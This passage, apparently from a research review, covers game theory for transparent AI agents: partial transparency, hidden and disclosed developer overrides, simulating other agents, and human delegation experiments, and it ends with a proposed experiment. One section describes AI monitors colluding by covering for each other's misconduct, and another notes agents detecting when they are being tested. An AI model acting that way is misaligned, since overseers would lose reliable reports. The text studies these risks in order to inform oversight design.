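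*Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* describes a more systematic method. A language model repeatedly rewrites a program as the best response to the opponent's code, using game scores and software tests as feedback. The method solved several coordination games and a cooperative foraging task. Players in those tasks gain by working together, so the results don't show how such a system would respond to a rival's override.

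### When programs know only part of the truth

Real counterparties will often see less than the full code, which Duclaux and colleagues call partial transparency. In their model, each program receives a belief about its opponent, which assigns a probability to every program the opponent might be. Under full transparency, the opponent's actual program has probability 1, and with no transparency, the probabilities do not depend on which program the opponent submits.

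The test used eight hand-written programs, including one that always cooperates, one that always defects and a version of FairBot with a limit on proof length. Each payoff was 1 lower than in the chip deal. Each program had a caution level. For instance, a program with a level of 0.8 cooperated only if it assigned at least 80 percent probability to facing an opponent with which it would cooperate under full transparency.

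Duclaux and colleagues measured transparency as the share of uncertainty about the opponent's identity that the signal removes. They calculated the equilibria for each combination of transparency and caution. They then simulated populations using replicator dynamics, in which programs that earn more than average become more common.

With signals based on how programs behave and a caution level of 0.8, every equilibrium at 47 percent transparency was mutual defection. At 48 percent, a fully cooperative equilibrium appeared and every simulated population reached it. The threshold was 14 percent at a caution level of 0.5 and full transparency for programs that required certainty. Signals based on the structure of the code produced a similar pattern. At low transparency, some populations cycled without settling, so cooperation did not rise perfectly smoothly.

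A few match-ups depend on an unsolved question about proof length, and these results assume one answer to it. With the opposite answer, high transparency still led to full cooperation, but there was no longer a single threshold.

The experiments support the idea that programs can cooperate without perfect knowledge of each other. They provide less evidence about overrides, because the submitted program always chose the action. An override can be a single extra line that barely changes a program's structure, so a signal based on structural similarity could easily miss it, even if it would substantially change the deal.

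A theorem in the same paper is closer to the case of a hidden override. Duclaux and colleagues proved that if a player can always switch to a program that takes a different action without changing what the other side observes, then in any equilibrium without randomisation, this player's action must be its best reply to the other side's action. A perfectly hidden override gives Alder much the same power, so in the chip deal both firms keep their batches. If both players have this power, the possible outcomes are those of the ordinary game without readable code.

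### When cooperation is collusion

Duclaux and colleagues present their results as a warning that greater transparency between AI systems could make oversight less reliable. Developers often have AI systems check or challenge one another on behalf of human overseers. If each system has an incentive to report the other's misconduct, but both would do better if neither did, they are in a Prisoner's Dilemma in which mutual cooperation means covering for each other. Duclaux and colleagues suggest that designers control how much such systems can learn about each other.

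A disclosed override could help the overseers here if it lets them make one system report the other even when the first system's program would have kept quiet. With the payoffs in these experiments, the earlier formula gives the same limit of 2/3, so the second system no longer gains by keeping quiet if it expects an override more than two thirds of the time. The override weakens a promise, as in the chip deal, but here the developer wants that effect.

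The experiments used simple fixed programs, so they do not show whether language models would collude in the same way. Duclaux and colleagues expect transparency to affect advanced models similarly.

### Running the other agent before dealing with it

A counterparty can also predict an agent by running a copy of it. Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2023), in *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players*, studied games in which one player can give up some payoff to simulate the other and learn its action.

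In Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer's main example, Alice is deciding whether to let a company's AI manage her $100,000 in savings. If the AI cooperates, she and the company gain $25,000 each. If it defects, the company gets $150,000 and Alice loses everything. Without simulation, she doesn't invest. If simulating the AI costs $7,000, there is an equilibrium in which she simulates it five times out of six and otherwise trusts it without checking, while the AI defects 7 percent of the time. Alice then gains $16,250 on average and the company gains $25,000. They proved that cheap simulation can bring similar gains in a broad class of trust games.

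Simulation can also hurt both sides. In another example, two people could start a profitable business, but one of them would then have to protect savings with a password. If the other can simulate the choice of password and steal the money, the first person refuses to start the business, so the loss of privacy leaves both worse off.

Simulation can also strengthen the other side's commitments, which then work much like threats. In one game, the simulator would normally get 2 and the other player 1. If the simulator can see the other player's action in advance, the other player can commit to a different action, and the simulator's best reply then gives the simulator 1 and the other player 2. In Chicken, if the simulator always simulates, the only remaining equilibrium is the one that favours the player being simulated. Birch's commitment on the testing line works in the same way, so Alder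 may do better if it cannot inspect Birch's final program.

*Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024) considers agents whose random choices nobody can predict. Simulating such an agent reveals how likely each choice is, but not which one the agent will make. Birch faces a similar limit if it can learn how often Alder uses an override but not whether Alder will use it in this deal.

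In their example, a robot that cooperates earns Alice and its owner, Bob, $20,000 each, while a robot that defects costs Alice $100,000. Simulation costs her $2,000. Bob could submit a robot that always cooperates, but he gains by lowering its cooperation rate to about 83 percent, the least Alice will accept once she has paid for the simulation. At that rate she can't recover the $2,000, so she has no reason to simulate, and in equilibrium she refuses the deal.

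The chip deal has the same weakness if Alder sets the override probability. At the 2/3 limit, Birch wouldn't pay even 100 euros for an inspection, because it would gain nothing from the deal. Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues found that a smaller option can help. If Alice can also make a safer, less profitable investment, and the robot can't tell which she has chosen, Bob must keep the cooperation rate at about 88 percent to attract the full investment. Both sides then profit if simulation is cheap enough. Birch might likewise offer to exchange only part of its batch, to give Alder a reason to keep its override narrow.

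These mathematical results assume players who respond perfectly, and neither paper includes a developer who can step in after the simulation. Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer add that simulation fails if the agent can tell it is being tested.

A counterparty may be able to predict an agent from its past choices, without running a copy. *Do Language Models Mix?* (2026) tested language models in matching pennies, a game in which players should be unpredictable. Without a randomising tool, the models nearly always made the same choice in a given situation. When they had the tool, some did not use it if their own prize was larger. An opponent that had watched relatively few choices could earn more than its equilibrium payoff, and could perhaps use what it learned against other agents built on the same model. A developer that leaves override decisions to a language model could therefore reveal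 its policy through the model's behaviour, even if it discloses nothing.

### People who hand decisions to agents

Experiments with people give some evidence on what happens when nobody can intervene midway. In *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma*, Fernández Domingos, Terrucha and colleagues (2022) put people in groups of six. Each person started with 40 units of money and could contribute 0, 2 or 4 units in each of ten rounds. If the group contributed less than 120 units in total, everyone had a 90 percent chance of losing whatever they had left.

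| Who made the contributions | Groups | Groups that met the target |
|---|---|---|
| People | 12 | 66.7% |
| Agents that people chose from a list | 15 | 87% |
| Agents that people customised | 8 | 87.5% |
| A mixture of people and agents | 16 | 68.8% |

Fernández Domingos and colleagues suggest that the agents worked as commitment devices, because their owners couldn't abandon the plan when tempted or when others contributed too little. But the samples are so small that two more successes would have raised the success rate for people playing directly to 83 percent.

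The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the power to intervene, because people who delegate must plan the whole game in advance, which could itself make them more cooperative. Fernández Domingos and colleagues cite an experiment by de Melo in which people behaved as fairly when they specified their choices for every situation beforehand as when they programmed an agent.

*Humans program artificial delegates to accurately solve collective-risk dilemmas but lack precision* (Terrucha, Fernández Domingos and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger study with 460 people in groups of four. A group that missed its target of 80 units had a 50 percent risk of losing everything. The participants then played a second game, which they had not expected. Those with agents could reprogram them between games but not during a game.

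When people could contribute only 0, 2 or 4 units per round, groups with agents contributed more than groups without them but did not meet the target significantly more often. When people could contribute any whole number from 0 to 4, 91 percent of the groups without agents met the target in each game, compared with about half of those with agents. The agents' total contributions varied widely around the target, and nobody could correct them midway.

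After a failure, people with agents contributed more in the next game. Being able to reprogram between games therefore did not destroy their willingness to cooperate, which fits the earlier point that a rewrite need not cause trouble if it comes before the next inspection. The poor success rate shows what a group can lose when nobody can make corrections during the game.

*Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (Han, Leibo and colleagues, 2026) also describes several less encouraging experiments, in which people cooperated less with artificial agents than with other people, and some were keen to exploit agents they expected to be cooperative. A human counterparty might therefore treat Alder's agent worse than it would treat Alder's staff, whether or not the agent has an override.

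### The missing experiment

None of these studies varied a disclosed override. A direct test could use the chip deal (a Prisoner's Dilemma), the testing line (Chicken) and the cyberthreat case (the waiting game). In every version, the same language model would read the other agent's code, then write the counterparty's program, which nobody could change afterwards. A person or another model would play the developer and try to maximise that side's payoff.

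Each game would have four versions:

- **Absent:** The developer has no override.
- **Hidden:** The developer has an override, but the counterparty sees the same code as in the absent version.
- **Disclosed:** The code shows the override. It lets the developer keep the chips, yield on the testing line or, in the waiting game, approve its agent's action at once.
- **Disclosed with limits:** A stop returns both batches in the chip deal and triggers the reduced schedule on the testing line, where the developer can no longer order its agent to yield. In the waiting game, officials can't approve anything until the other agent has chosen.

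The experimenter would tell the counterparty, truthfully, that one in five agents whose code shows no override has a hidden one. In the chip deal and on the testing line, that share is too small to change the counterparty's choice. In the waiting game, a first agent whose code shows no override has an 80 percent chance of being free to act. If the counterparty expects free agents to act, it will act too, because 80 percent is above the 2/3 threshold.

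The table lists the counterparty's predicted choice, then the payoffs, with the developer's first. It shows the credibility view in its strongest form, in which the code makes no difference.

| Game and view | Absent | Hidden | Disclosed | Disclosed with limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Chip deal:** exploitation | Release (3, 3) | Release (4, 0) | Keep (1, 1) | Release (3, 3) |
| **Chip deal:** conditional cooperation | Release (3, 3) | Release (4, 0) | Keep (1, 1) | Release (3, 3) |
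| **Chip deal:** credibility | Release if it trusts the developer | Same | Same | Same |
| **Testing line:** exploitation | Yield (3, 3) | Yield (3, 3) | Hold firm (1, 4) | Hold firm (1, 1) |
| **Testing line:** conditional cooperation | Yield (3, 3) | Yield (3, 3) | Hold firm (1, 4) | Yield (3, 3) |
| **Testing line:** credibility | Yield if it expects the developer to stand firm | Same | Same | Same |
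| **Waiting game:** exploitation | Act (3, 3) | Act (3, 3) | Act (3, 3) | Wait (6, 6) |
| **Waiting game:** conditional cooperation | Act (3, 3) | Act (3, 3) | Act (3, 3) | Wait (6, 6) |
| **Waiting game:** credibility | Wait if it expects officials to hold back | Same | Same | Same |

The exploitation and conditional-cooperation views differ in their predictions for only one cell, the limited override on the testing line, because only one of them implies that a milder fallback encourages the counterparty to hold firm. The other cells mainly test both views against the credibility view. For that comparison, the experimenter should also vary the developer's record in past deals. If the credibility view is right, the counterparty's choices will change with the record but not with the code.

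A second run of the chip deal and the testing line could raise the share of hidden overrides to 90 percent. The counterparty should then no longer trust code just because it shows no override, so the counterparty should keep its sensors in the chip deal and hold firm in the testing line. On the conditional-cooperation view, disclosing a limited override would restore cooperation in both games.

A counterparty that doesn't exploit a disclosed override may have misread the code, or understood it and chosen not to exploit it. Experimenters should therefore have the model report, before it submits its program, who can still change the other agent's decision and how likely that is. They should also compare a model told to maximise its payoff with one told to avoid exploitation, since the goals that Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner gave their agents strongly affected the agents' tactics. Running the same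 games with human counterparties would show whether the results are specific to language models.
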